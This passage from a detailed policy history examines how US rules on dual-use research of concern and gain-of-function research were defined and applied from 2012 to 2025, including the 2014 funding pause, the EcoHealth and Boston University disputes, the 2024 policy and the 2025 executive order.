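Within 60 days of the 2012 policy, agencies had to tell the president's homeland security adviser how many of their projects involved a listed agent and how many also involved a listed effect. Within 90 days, they had to report how many were DURC, then send updates twice a year. The policy did not require them to publish any of these totals, so most of the public evidence is indirect.

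The evidence suggests that serious cases were rare, or at least that reviewers seldom found them. According to the National Academies, NSABB reviewed six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017. Campbell told the Academies' committee that six papers submitted to *Nature* in 2015 and 2016 needed a technical assessment, and that the journal rejected none of them because of the risk. By June 2017, no agency had reported using voluntary redaction for any project under the 2012 policy.

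DURC looks more common in a later survey of biosafety staff. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports that 123 of 350 respondents (35%) said their workplace conducted what they considered DURC. The share was 52% among those at government institutions and 17% among those at commercial ones. These figures are compatible with the small number of manuscripts, because a workplace with one DURC project counts the same as one with 20, and several respondents might work at the same place.

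The survey also found that institutions with larger biosafety teams were more likely to conduct research subject to the policy. This may be because institutions that do more dangerous work hire more safety staff. Larger teams may also recognise cases that smaller ones miss, in which case the number of reported projects depends partly on how thoroughly institutions look for them.

The three totals that agencies sent to the White House would be more informative together than the last one alone. Suppose two agencies each have 200 projects with listed agents and each report two as DURC. If the first agency found 40 projects with a listed effect, its reviewers cleared 38 of them at the last step, and an outsider could ask why. If the second found only two, it ruled out the other 198 earlier, perhaps because investigators did not recognise the effects in their own work. Even all three totals would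 not cover dangerous research on agents that were not on the list. Estimating how much of that there was would require applying the definition to a wider sample of projects. Some institutions voluntarily reviewed all of their pathogen research, and their records would be a good place to start.

The number of projects also cannot show whether review made anyone safer. The absence of redactions might mean that reviewers had dealt with the dangers earlier, that there were few dangers to begin with, or that nobody wanted to repeat the 2011 argument.

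### Whether reviewers agreed

There is even less evidence on whether different committees would classify the same project the same way. Some institutions warned in 2013 that reviews might vary considerably, and that some committees would lack the expertise to identify DURC. The government responded with guidance, training materials and minimum requirements for committee membership. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a 2014 article, notes that after the Fink report many organisations called for reviews of risks and benefits, but that little was said publicly about how these reviews were done. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, wrote that weighing risks against benefits was probably the most complicated part of the 2012 policy and had received curiously little attention.

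The best-documented case is still the NSABB vote of March 2012. All 18 voting members had the same manuscripts and could question their authors. The board concluded that both papers still raised dual-use concerns, but its members split two to one over whether Fouchier's could readily be misused. They were voting on publication rather than applying the new policy's three-part test, and the case was unusually hard, so the split is weak evidence of how often committees would disagree over routine projects. It does show that experts with the same information could disagree about "directly misapplied", the phrase on which the definition depends.

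A better test would give many reviewers the same set of projects and compare their answers. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, published in 2025, calls data on reviewers' judgement "critical" to improving the process. The government could have gathered some of this data, because funders and institutions were judging projects under the same definition.

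### Horsepox

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper describing how it had built horsepox virus, which may no longer exist in nature, from synthetic DNA. Critics mainly feared that the work would make it easier to re-create smallpox, a close relative. The team had private funding and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends the project, alongside the H5N1 papers, as a case study for training reviewers.

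The US policies did not cover this work, since they applied to foreign institutions only if US money supported research there with a listed agent. Even if the project had been at an American university with federal grants, the review would have ended at the first step, because horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents.

Removing the list of agents would not have fully solved the problem either. Re-creating an extinct virus resembles the seventh effect, but that effect covered only listed agents. The other six mostly concern changes to an agent or its hosts, whereas the team was trying to reproduce a known virus. A reviewer who ignored both lists and applied only the definition would still have had to decide whether the work could be "directly misapplied", given that an attacker would need to repeat it with a different, more dangerous virus. The mousepox paper had raised the same difficulty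 in 2001.

The policy would have covered an attempt to build smallpox virus itself, because that virus was on the list and eradicated, but it did not cover the project that might have taught someone how to do it. The 2002 poliovirus synthesis and the mousepox experiment would not have been covered either, because neither virus was on the list.

### The case for a short list

The people who wrote the policy knew it would miss some DURC. The 2014 text states that research outside its scope may also be DURC and allows institutions to review more than it requires. Officials kept the list short because institutional review was new to many institutions, and they planned to consider widening it once they had some experience.

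A short list is easy to apply. Laboratory managers can check their inventory against 15 names without guessing what an experiment might produce. An institution with none of the agents doesn't need a committee, and scientists know before they apply for a grant whether they will face a review. The list is close to the simple first step that Alan Pearson asked NSABB for in 2007.

Of the 18 comments on the draft that addressed widening the scope, 11 preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one, and eight warned that a wider scope would harm research. But these comments were mostly predictions, and many came from the institutions that would have to do the reviewing. One institution that already reviewed all of its recombinant DNA and high-containment research for dual-use concerns reported no additional burden. But NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that institutions reviewing all of their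 pathogen research did take on extra work, and that the amount depended on how much of that research they had.

The policy was also predictable only in its first step, because investigators and committees then had to foresee a project's effects and judge how directly someone could misuse its results. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the idea of dual use had failed to clearly identify which research needed more scrutiny. Speakers at the National Academies' meetings called the policy both too broad and too narrow. The complaint that it was too narrow is the stronger one, because a dangerous project with an unlisted agent never entered the process, while a harmless project with a listed agent could usually leave it after one or two committee decisions.

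One comment in 2013 suggested dropping the list of agents and reviewing any research that might produce one of the seven effects. The limits of the list became apparent in October 2014, when the government paused funding for certain experiments with influenza and with the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, about three weeks after releasing the institutional policy. Neither coronavirus was among the 15 agents. In 2023, NSABB recommended an approach similar to the one in the 2013 comment, for all human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins. It found that the policies had met their original aim but reached only a small fraction of life-science research, and that a list was inherently less adaptable than other approaches.

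## 2014 to 2023: the gain-of-function funding pause and the rule that replaced it

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax bacteria and bird flu virus, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function research, meaning research that gives an organism new or enhanced properties. But they made officials less confident that laboratories could contain viruses deliberately made more dangerous. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for some gain-of-function research until it had a policy. It planned to finish the policy in under a year, but the pause lasted more than three.

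### What the pause covered

The U.S. Government (2014) withheld new funding from projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more pathogenic in mammals, or more transmissible between mammals by the respiratory route. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

The pause covered fewer kinds of pathogen than the 2012 policy on dual-use research, which listed 15 agents. But it applied to every influenza virus, including seasonal strains, according to a set of answers the U.S. Government (2014) issued that November. It set no minimum for the increase, and reviewers had no final step at which they could release a project because its effect was trivial. The answers excluded computer models and experiments on isolated viral genes, since these produce no virus that can replicate.

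Agencies ordered a stop to affected work funded under contracts, but they could only ask scientists who already had grants to pause.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, warning that the number might change, and wrote to the scientists in charge to ask them to assess whether the pause applied to their work. The letters went to 14 institutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). By December 2014 the NIH had let seven studies resume, five that used mice to study MERS and two on influenza, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014). When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that 21 projects had been paused and 10 later exempted, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

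### Why mouse experiments and surveillance stopped

Scientists had no rodent in which to test drugs and vaccines against MERS, so they planned to alter the virus until it made mice sicker. The pause covered this work because it would make the virus more pathogenic in a mammal, even if the same change had no effect in people. Five days after the announcement, Kanta Subbarao, a biologist at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most of this research, told NSABB that the pause would halt such work in the middle of an outbreak (KPBS, 2014).

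At a National Academies meeting that December, coronavirus researchers convinced Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, who said that ending the moratorium on coronavirus work seemed "reasonable and prudent". The next day some of the researchers heard they could restart their work, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). So people on both sides of the larger dispute agreed that the wording had covered experiments it should not have.

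The pause was harder to apply to surveillance. It exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless someone could reasonably anticipate that the tests would make a virus more transmissible or pathogenic. Sampling birds and sequencing their viruses would not do this. But a surveillance laboratory may also grow a new flu strain in cells or animals to see how it behaves, and flu viruses adapt as they grow. The government said it did not intend to affect surveillance generally, but KPBS reported that at least one stop-work order covered flu surveillance. Vaccine developers had a similar problem because they look for strains that grow unusually well and could not always rule out that such a strain would also be more harmful.

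Viruses mutate constantly, as the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out in Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*, so it was difficult to decide how much deliberate change one could "reasonably anticipate" would make a virus more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service instead told Congress that the pause applied where "the intent of the research" was to enhance a virus. On that reading, a surveillance project that might enhance a virus by accident would have been exempt, but under the actual text it might not have been.

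Officials also applied the words cautiously. NIAID used "a fairly broad interpretation" and at first paused more projects than it later found to be within the terms, according to the NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). NIAID was understandably cautious, because it could restart a harmless project later but could not undo a dangerous one. But many researchers had stopped work without knowing whether the pause applied to them, said Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that the NIH hired to study the risks, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). Ritterson wanted the government to name people who could tell a scientist that a project was not of concern. The official totals exclude projects that scientists abandoned on their own.

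Ron Fouchier, whose bird flu experiments had started the dispute, also received stop-work orders. He asked the government for a better definition instead of applying for a waiver, so that the rest of his laboratory's work could continue.

### The Gryphon risk-benefit study

Gryphon had eight months to compare the risks of research on modified influenza and coronaviruses with those of research on the unmodified viruses. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) divided the work into a quantitative study of accidents, a partly quantitative study of theft and misuse, and an assessment of benefits. The full report was about 1,000 pages long.

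The accident study followed a chain of events in which something goes wrong in a laboratory, a virus gets past containment, a worker becomes infected, the infection spreads locally, and it then escapes local control. Only a small fraction of events at each stage lead to the next. Gryphon could model the later stages from existing knowledge of how these viruses spread, but it had very little data on how often laboratory accidents happen, so it could not reliably estimate how likely an accident was with either a modified or an unmodified virus. It instead estimated how many times worse an accident with a modified virus would be than the same accident with an unmodified one.

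Of the changes to coronaviruses, greater transmissibility between mammals raised the risk most, assuming it carried over to people. Making the viruses grow better in culture would also make infections of laboratory workers more likely. For seasonal flu, the most dangerous changes were greater transmissibility, greater virulence and the ability to evade existing immunity. For bird flu, the main one was transmissibility between mammals. Only some of the changes Gryphon studied raised the risk substantially, by five to ten times or more, and a doubling was probably within the margin of error.

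Gryphon found that no modification greatly increased the risk from pandemic flu. This result depended largely on using the 1918 virus as the comparison, because that virus is already so dangerous that scientists could hardly make it much worse. The same experiments might have looked far riskier compared with a milder pandemic strain. The choice was defensible. Gryphon made it because the government already allowed research on the 1918 virus, which suggested that society accepted that level of risk.

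Relative figures can also mislead when baseline risks differ. Suppose one experiment multiplies a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic by ten, and another doubles a one-in-a-thousand chance. The first adds nine chances in a million and the second adds a thousand, even though a doubling looks smaller than a tenfold increase. The NSABB Working Group praised the study but said its results were hard to interpret without absolute baselines.

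The study found that the most likely misuse threat was an insider with access to a pathogen, or an outsider working with such an insider. It concluded that future publications would add little risk, mostly because the information an attacker would want was already available. The benefits section compared gain-of-function experiments with safer alternatives and identified some benefits that only gain-of-function work seemed able to provide. But it did not estimate how likely those benefits were or how much they would matter, so nobody could calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Fouchier had predicted in 2014 that "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

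### NSABB's 2016 advice

NSABB met to finalise its recommendations on 24 May 2016. It advised the government to stop treating gain-of-function research as one category, since most of it raised no particular concern, and to give extra review only to "gain-of-function research of concern". A project belonged in this group if one could reasonably anticipate that it would generate a pathogen with both of these attributes:

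1. it is likely highly transmissible and could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people;
2. it is likely highly virulent and likely to cause significant illness or death in humans.

The NSABB Working Group explained most of these terms. "Highly transmissible" meant able to keep spreading from person to person. "Uncontrollable" meant that officials would have few options beyond isolation and quarantine, for instance because people had no immunity or an effective drug was in short supply. Scientists could judge both attributes from human cases or from experiments in suitable animals. A project counted even if it only added transmissibility to a virus that was already deadly to people, and so did a series of small steps towards a pathogen with both attributes.

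The definition describes the pathogen at the end of the project, whereas the pause had been about how the project changed it. *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) uses hypothetical projects to probe the boundaries of an earlier draft, and at the May meeting Corey Meyer raised two that the board might want to exclude. In one, a scientist adds a gene for a green fluorescent protein to the SARS virus. The new virus is highly transmissible and virulent, but no more dangerous than the original. In the other, a scientist gives a weakened laboratory strain some traits from its wild relative, which makes the strain more virulent but no worse than what already exists in nature.

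Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, objected at the same meeting that the draft did not fit the study's findings on immune-evasion experiments. Gryphon had rated changes that help the virus evade immunity among the riskiest for seasonal flu, but the working group generally did not consider the immune-evasion studies used to choose vaccine strains a significant risk. The group was probably thinking of how routine and useful these studies are, which is a reason to permit them after weighing the benefits but not a reason to think the risk is low.

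Under the board's proposal, scientists and their institutions would flag possible cases, the funding agency would confirm them, and a panel from the agency's parent department would review them before the agency awarded money. The panel would apply eight principles, including that the research has scientific merit, its benefits justify its risks, no safer method would work as well, and the pathogen could arise naturally. The board wanted equivalent oversight of privately funded work.

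It decided against a list of forbidden experiments because it thought principles would adapt better to new circumstances. The working group's only example of a study that probably should not happen was putting a virulence gene from an unrelated organism into a virus that spreads through the air. One member, Patrick Fitch, proposed collecting data on how institutional committees reached their decisions, so that committees would be less likely to classify the same project differently. The board agreed that such information would help.

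### The 2017 framework

In January 2017 the White House published OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which asked federal departments to set up reviews broadly similar to those NSABB had recommended. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of the NIH, did so. Its framework took effect on 19 December 2017, the day the NIH lifted the pause.

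HHS defined a potential pandemic pathogen by NSABB's two attributes, almost word for word. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) was one that resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. That requirement excluded Meyer's fluorescent SARS virus. HHS also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, however dangerous, and pathogens that scientists modified during surveillance or while developing and producing vaccines.

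| | 2014 pause | 2017 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any |
| Effect that counts | More pathogenic, or more transmissible by the respiratory route | Enhanced, and as a result likely both highly transmissible and highly virulent |
| In which hosts | Mammals | Humans |
| Foresight | Reasonably anticipated | Reasonably anticipated |
| Main exclusions | Tests of natural viruses, unless likely to enhance them | Natural pathogens, surveillance, vaccine development and production |

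A MERS virus that had become deadlier only to mice would have fallen under the pause but not the framework. The framework's exclusions prevented the other problems of 2014 from recurring, but they depended on a project's purpose rather than on what it might create. Inglesby rightly objected in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that calling an experiment surveillance does nothing to reduce the danger from a new strain. An exclusion for sampling and sequencing would have protected ordinary surveillance without exempting surveillance projects that modified a virus.

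If the funding agency, usually the NIH, thought a proposal might create, transfer or use an ePPP, it referred the proposal to an HHS committee with expertise in science, biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health. The committee made a recommendation, and the agency then decided whether to fund the work. Scientists and universities had no formal duty to identify ePPP research, although NSABB had wanted identification to start with them.

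The committee applied eight criteria similar to NSABB's principles, but HHS replaced the requirement that a pathogen could arise naturally with one that it be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longstanding critic of this research, thought it too weak to require only that the risks be "justified" compared with the benefits. Another criterion required that there be no safer way to answer the scientific question. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, pointed out that a scientist could satisfy it by asking a narrow enough question. For example, only the dangerous experiment can show whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets.

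By early 2023 the HHS committee had reviewed three projects. Two were bird flu projects in the laboratories of Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, the scientists behind the 2012 papers. HHS approved both without announcing it, and the public found out from journalists in February 2019. HHS did not publish its reviewers' names or reasoning.

Three projects in five years is far fewer than the 21 that the NIH paused in 2014. Some of the difference was intended, since the framework left out the mouse experiments and most seasonal flu research. But the committee could only review what the NIH sent it, and outsiders could not see which projects the NIH had considered but not referred. The low number could therefore mean that the definition covered the right projects or that the NIH referred too few.

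### EcoHealth Alliance and the tenfold limit

The best-known dispute over these rules concerned a grant that began before the pause. In 2014 the NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies diseases in wildlife, to find out which bat coronaviruses might infect people. As part of the work, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China gave a bat coronavirus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses. A coronavirus uses its spike protein to attach to a host's cells, so this let them test whether viruses known mainly from their genetic sequences could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, the researchers used eight different spikes and showed that WIV1 could infect human cells with them.

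U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the NIH, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that in 2016 NIH staff who managed the grant sent some of the proposed experiments to an internal committee that decided whether the pause applied. The proposals included similar hybrids based on the MERS virus. NIAID first told EcoHealth that the work appeared to fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that WIV1 was not known to have infected people, and that similar hybrids had been less harmful than the viruses they came from.

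NIAID accepted this in July 2016. It reasoned that the spikes came from distantly related bat viruses and that published experiments with similar hybrids had found reduced pathogenicity, so nobody could reasonably anticipate an enhancement. But it required the researchers to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than "1 log" (a factor of ten) better than the virus that supplied its backbone. EcoHealth had suggested that limit.

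This rule was unusually precise, but it did not specify whether "growth" meant growth in cells or in animals, how long after infection to measure it, or whether to count infectious particles or copies of the virus's genetic material. Growth is also only a rough guide to danger, because a virus can multiply quickly in the lungs without spreading well to the next host.

These gaps mattered when the Wuhan researchers infected mice that carried the human version of the protein the spike attaches to. Early in the infection, the lungs of mice given hybrid viruses contained far more than ten times as much viral genetic material as those of mice given WIV1. Mice given one of the hybrids also became sicker. In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately but had not. EcoHealth answered that it had described the experiment in its April 2018 annual report,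 that it had measured genetic material and not infectious virus, and that the difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment.

EcoHealth's point about measurement was a fair reading of the condition. But such a limit is meant to make researchers pause and ask when something unexpected happens, and an annual report is a poor way to do that. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and in January 2025 barred it from federal grants for five years, partly because of this failure to report.

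### How both sides could cite a text

The argument became political because COVID-19 was first detected in Wuhan, and whether the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research there became part of a much larger dispute over who was to blame for the pandemic. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, the director of NIAID, of misleading Congress by denying that the NIH had funded such research. Fauci replied that NIH experts had examined the work and found it was not gain-of-function research.

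They were using different definitions. The U.S. Government, in its answers of November 2014, had described gain of function as "any modification of a biological agent that confers new or enhanced activity". The Wuhan experiments fit that description fairly well, as do thousands of harmless experiments. At a hearing in 2024, the NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, acknowledged that the NIH had funded research in Wuhan that was gain of function in this generic sense, and added that such work needs no special regulation. When Fauci denied that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research there, he was using the narrower definition from the government's policies.

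Even the narrower texts could be read in more than one way. Critics such as Ebright could argue that the pause referred to pathogenicity in "mammals", which includes mice, and that it applied where an enhancement "may be" reasonably anticipated. The researchers were exchanging spikes because they did not know which ones would work well with the human protein. The NIH's defenders could reply that WIV1 already infected human cells, so a hybrid that did the same had gained nothing, and that the best available evidence suggested the hybrids would be weaker. They could also note that WIV1 is a relative of the SARS virus, and that the pause named only "SARS viruses" without saying how close a relative had to be to count.

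In 2021 the NIH gave a further reason, that these bat viruses had not been shown to infect people. This is a good argument under the 2017 framework, which required a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in humans, but a weak one under the pause, which did not mention humans. The critics' case is also stronger under the pause. Neither text settles whether a reasonable expert would have anticipated the result in 2016. NIAID had stopped the MERS mouse experiments in 2014 under the pause's wording, although the scientists involved thought those viruses would be worse only for mice, so it did not apply that wording equally broadly in both cases.

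### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid COVID-19 virus they had made by combining the spike of Omicron, then the dominant variant, with the rest of an early strain from 2020. They wanted to know whether the spike explained why Omicron caused milder disease. In a type of mouse very susceptible to the virus, the early strain killed all the animals, the hybrid killed 80%, and Omicron killed none. This suggested that much of Omicron's mildness came from parts of the virus other than the spike.

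Newspapers reported that scientists had created a virus with an 80% death rate. The university responded that the hybrid was less lethal than the strain the researchers had started from. Both descriptions used the same numbers but different baselines. The hybrid was much more lethal to these mice than Omicron and somewhat less lethal than the early strain. The framework referred to enhancing "a pathogen" and did not specify which parent to use as the baseline when a virus has two.

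EcoHealth's grant condition would have settled this, because it named the backbone as the comparison, and the backbone here was the early strain. But besides changing lethality, Omicron's spike let the early strain evade much of the immunity that people had from vaccines, and NSABB had listed lack of immunity as one of the things that make a virus hard to control. Someone worried about the experiment would have cared most about the combination of Omicron's immune evasion and the early strain's severity, which comparing death rates in unvaccinated mice cannot measure. The mice were also a poor guide to absolute risk, since the early strain killed all of them but only a small percentage of infected people.

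A local biosafety committee and Boston's public health authority had approved the work, but nobody had asked NIAID. The university said it did not have to, because it had paid for the experiments itself and NIAID's grants had only helped to develop some of the tools. NIAID officials said they would have expected to hear about the work beforehand. The framework applied to research that HHS funded, but it was unclear how much of an experiment a grant had to pay for before the framework covered the whole experiment.

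### The 2023 reviews

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the framework in January 2023. It mainly criticised HHS for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The NIH and other funding agencies had to refer any research that met this standard to HHS for review, but each could interpret it differently, so some proposals that needed review might not get it. The auditors recommended that HHS work with the agencies to write down a standard. They also wanted HHS to publish more about who conducted the reviews and how they applied the criteria.

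NSABB chose the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in 2006, and officials reused it in the 2012 policy, the pause and the 2017 framework without saying how likely a result had to be or whose prediction counted. The lack of a definition did limited harm when the phrase was only one step in a longer assessment, but under the 2017 framework the NIH used its own interpretation of the phrase to decide whether anyone else would see a proposal.

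In February 2022, the government asked the NSABB to evaluate both the framework and the policies on dual-use research. The board finished its own review in March 2023 (NSABB, 2023). It thought the focus on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent was too narrow. A virus that spreads very easily but kills a modest share of those it infects can still cause a catastrophe, as happened with COVID-19. The board proposed replacing "highly" with "moderately or highly" and adding a condition that the pathogen be likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also made clear that the starting pathogen need not have any pandemic potential.

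The board wanted to remove the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. It recommended that scientists and institutions help identify ePPP research, and that the government combine its ePPP and dual-use rules into one system. It also repeated its 2016 advice to extend oversight to research without federal money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Gryphon estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens took place in the private sector, so the gap was substantial. The government adopted a wider policy in 2024.

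The timing made a calm response to the board's recommendations less likely. Vaida and Haelle noted in their summary of the recommendations that Republicans in Congress had begun hearings in February on the origins of COVID-19 and the oversight of gain-of-function research.

### The virologists' objection

Many virologists thought the debate overlooked what their work involves. In January 2023, 156 of them published a commentary defending gain-of-function methods as a basic part of their field. To find out what a gene does, a scientist removes or changes it and sees which abilities the virus loses or gains. Researchers have used these methods to make vaccine strains that grow well in the laboratory and viruses that attack tumours. Most of the viruses involved could not cause a pandemic before or after the experiment, and a mutation that helps a virus in one host often makes it worse at infecting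 another. The virologists also pointed to the existing layers of review and warned that broad new rules would slow preparations for the next outbreak.

Defenders of gain-of-function research were right about most virology, and their opponents largely agreed. NSABB had found in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and critics like Inglesby and Lipsitch objected to that subset. Lipsitch complained that experiments to create potential pandemic viruses had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness". Evidence that gain-of-function methods are useful in general does not answer his objection, because safer uses of the methods could account for nearly all of the benefit.

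The virologists' stronger argument was that a wider definition in 2023 could halt useful research, as the pause had in 2014. The short and apparently reasonable wording of that pause had stopped work on a mouse model for testing MERS drugs and vaccines during an outbreak, and other scientists had stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause applied to them. A wider definition could disrupt more research, especially if officials lowered the bar to "moderately" virulent before anyone had explained "reasonably anticipated". Supporters of a wider rule could answer that the MERS studies had restarted within about two months, whereas the escape of a pandemic virus from a laboratory could not be reversed. How much weight to give each argument depended on how often dangerous projects went unreviewed. Neither side had good evidence on that, because no outside body routinely checked the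 proposals that the NIH had decided not to refer.

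## 2024 to 2026: a wider US policy and a new executive order

In May 2024 the White House merged its two dual-use policies and the 2017 framework into one, following much of NSABB's advice from the year before. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) gave agencies and universities a year to prepare and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The 2024 policy is still worth examining because it answered several questions that earlier policies had left open, and later drafters dropped some of those answers.

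### The two categories of 2024

Category 1 was dual-use research of concern (DURC). As in 2012, a project had to involve a listed agent, be reasonably anticipated to produce a listed outcome, and meet the definition of DURC. But the list of agents grew from 15 to cover all the select agents and every human pathogen in the NIH's Risk Group 4 (the most dangerous). It also covered human pathogens in Risk Group 3, the next group down, except for a few, including HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. A human pathogen with no risk group was also included if the standard US safety manual recommended one of the two highest levels of containment.

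The nine outcomes mostly split the seven effects of 2012 more finely, with a few additions, such as producing a new toxin. The drafters also removed a 2012 exemption for disrupting a vaccine when there was a clinical or agricultural justification.

Category 2 replaced the 2017 framework for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPP), and the government renamed these agents "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Category 2 had no list of agents, so any pathogen could qualify, however harmless at the start, if experts would reasonably anticipate that the project would make it able to spread uncontrollably and cause moderate to severe disease in people. NSABB had asked for both changes. The government also added immune evasion to the outcomes that counted, so Boston University's hybrid coronavirus would probably have needed review regardless of which parent strain reviewers compared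 it with.

In both categories, the scientist made the first assessment, the institution's review committee checked it, and the funding agency verified the committee's conclusion. Category 2 projects then went to a multidisciplinary panel in the agency's parent department.

| | 2012 policy | 2024 policy, Category 1 | 2024 policy, Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 agents and toxins | All select agents, all of Risk Group 4, most of Risk Group 3 | Any pathogen that has pandemic potential or could gain it |
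| Outcomes | Seven | Nine | Four |
| Final test | Others could directly misapply the results | Others could misuse the results with little or no modification | The pathogen may seriously threaten public health, health systems or national security |
| Reviewers | Funding agency, joined by the institution from 2015 | Institution and funding agency | Institution, funding agency and parent department |

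The government also defined "reasonably anticipated", as its auditors had urged in 2023. An outcome met the standard if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would think it technically possible but highly unlikely. The definition made expert judgment the test and meant that an outcome didn't have to be the most probable one to count, so a 5% chance of making a virus far more transmissible would probably qualify. It set no numerical threshold, so two virologists could still disagree about whether a 1% chance is trivial.

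The 2024 policy also dropped the phrase "directly misapplied". Reviewers would instead consider whether someone could do harm with the results after "no, or only minor, modification", which is easier to judge. For example, transferring the mousepox result to a virus that infects people is hard to call a minor modification.

### Wider coverage and more work

The Center for Health Security (2025), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, called the policy a strong step towards preventing serious accidents and misuse. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024), thought it made only "modest changes" to a deeply inadequate system.

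The wider policy clearly meant more work for institutions. Suppose a university has two laboratories that use the 15 agents listed in 2012 and 30 that use other Risk Group 3 pathogens. Its committee would go from following two laboratories to 32. Many of the added laboratories would study how familiar microbes resist drugs or infect cells, and such work easily matches one of the nine outcomes.

The government limited this burden by requiring the committee's formal review only after a funding agency had judged a proposal's scientific merit and was considering funding it. Committees would not have spent time on the many proposals that fail. The remaining burden seems reasonable for covering dangerous work that the 2012 list missed, but nobody found out how large it would be. Institutions had prepared for the new requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive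 Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), but the NIH abandoned them the day after they were due to begin.

### The May 2025 executive order

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), replaced the two categories with a single one, "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The order covered such research if it "could result in significant societal consequences" and would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes.

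The outcomes in the order closely matched the seven effects from 2012, including drug resistance, a wider host range and the revival of an extinct agent. The 2012 policy applied those effects only to 15 agents, and reviewers could exempt a project that did not meet the definition of DURC. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, and its only other filter was the phrase about societal consequences, which it left undefined.

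The drafters also dropped "reasonably anticipated" a year after the government had finally defined it. Under "seek or achieve", a project counts if its scientists want the outcome or if it happens. If a surveillance laboratory could easily foresee making a flu strain more transmissible but didn't want to, its work would fall outside the definition until the strain became more transmissible.

The two sentences of the definition are also hard to reconcile. Suppose a scientist makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to an antibiotic to find out which gene is responsible. Drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes. But a resistant bacterium may be no better than an ordinary one at causing disease or spreading, so the experiment arguably does not meet the criteria in the first sentence.

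The order required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. Elsewhere, they had to suspend any such research they funded at least until a new policy was ready. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 90 days to revise the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money.

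The penalties were heavier than in any earlier policy on this research. After a violation, a scientist or institution could lose current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for more, and the government could treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the scientist's employer. Every life-science grant would also include a term making compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses. A university that wrongly certified its compliance could therefore owe far more than the grant.

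### How the NIH searched its grants

On 7 May, the NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting new applications for research that met the order's definition (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In a second *Implementation Update* (2025) on 18 June, the agency said it would end or suspend existing projects, including unfunded collaborations, and gave every grant holder until 30 June to look for work it had missed. The order allowed agency heads to make exceptions and report them to OSTP, but the NIH said it would not accept requests for any.

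NIAID, the NIH's infectious disease institute, drew up the list for its own grants. Its staff first identified projects that might fall under the definition, then narrowed the list to those they judged did. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause on every project they had first identified. The NIH said in a statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" because final decisions had to wait for the new policy.

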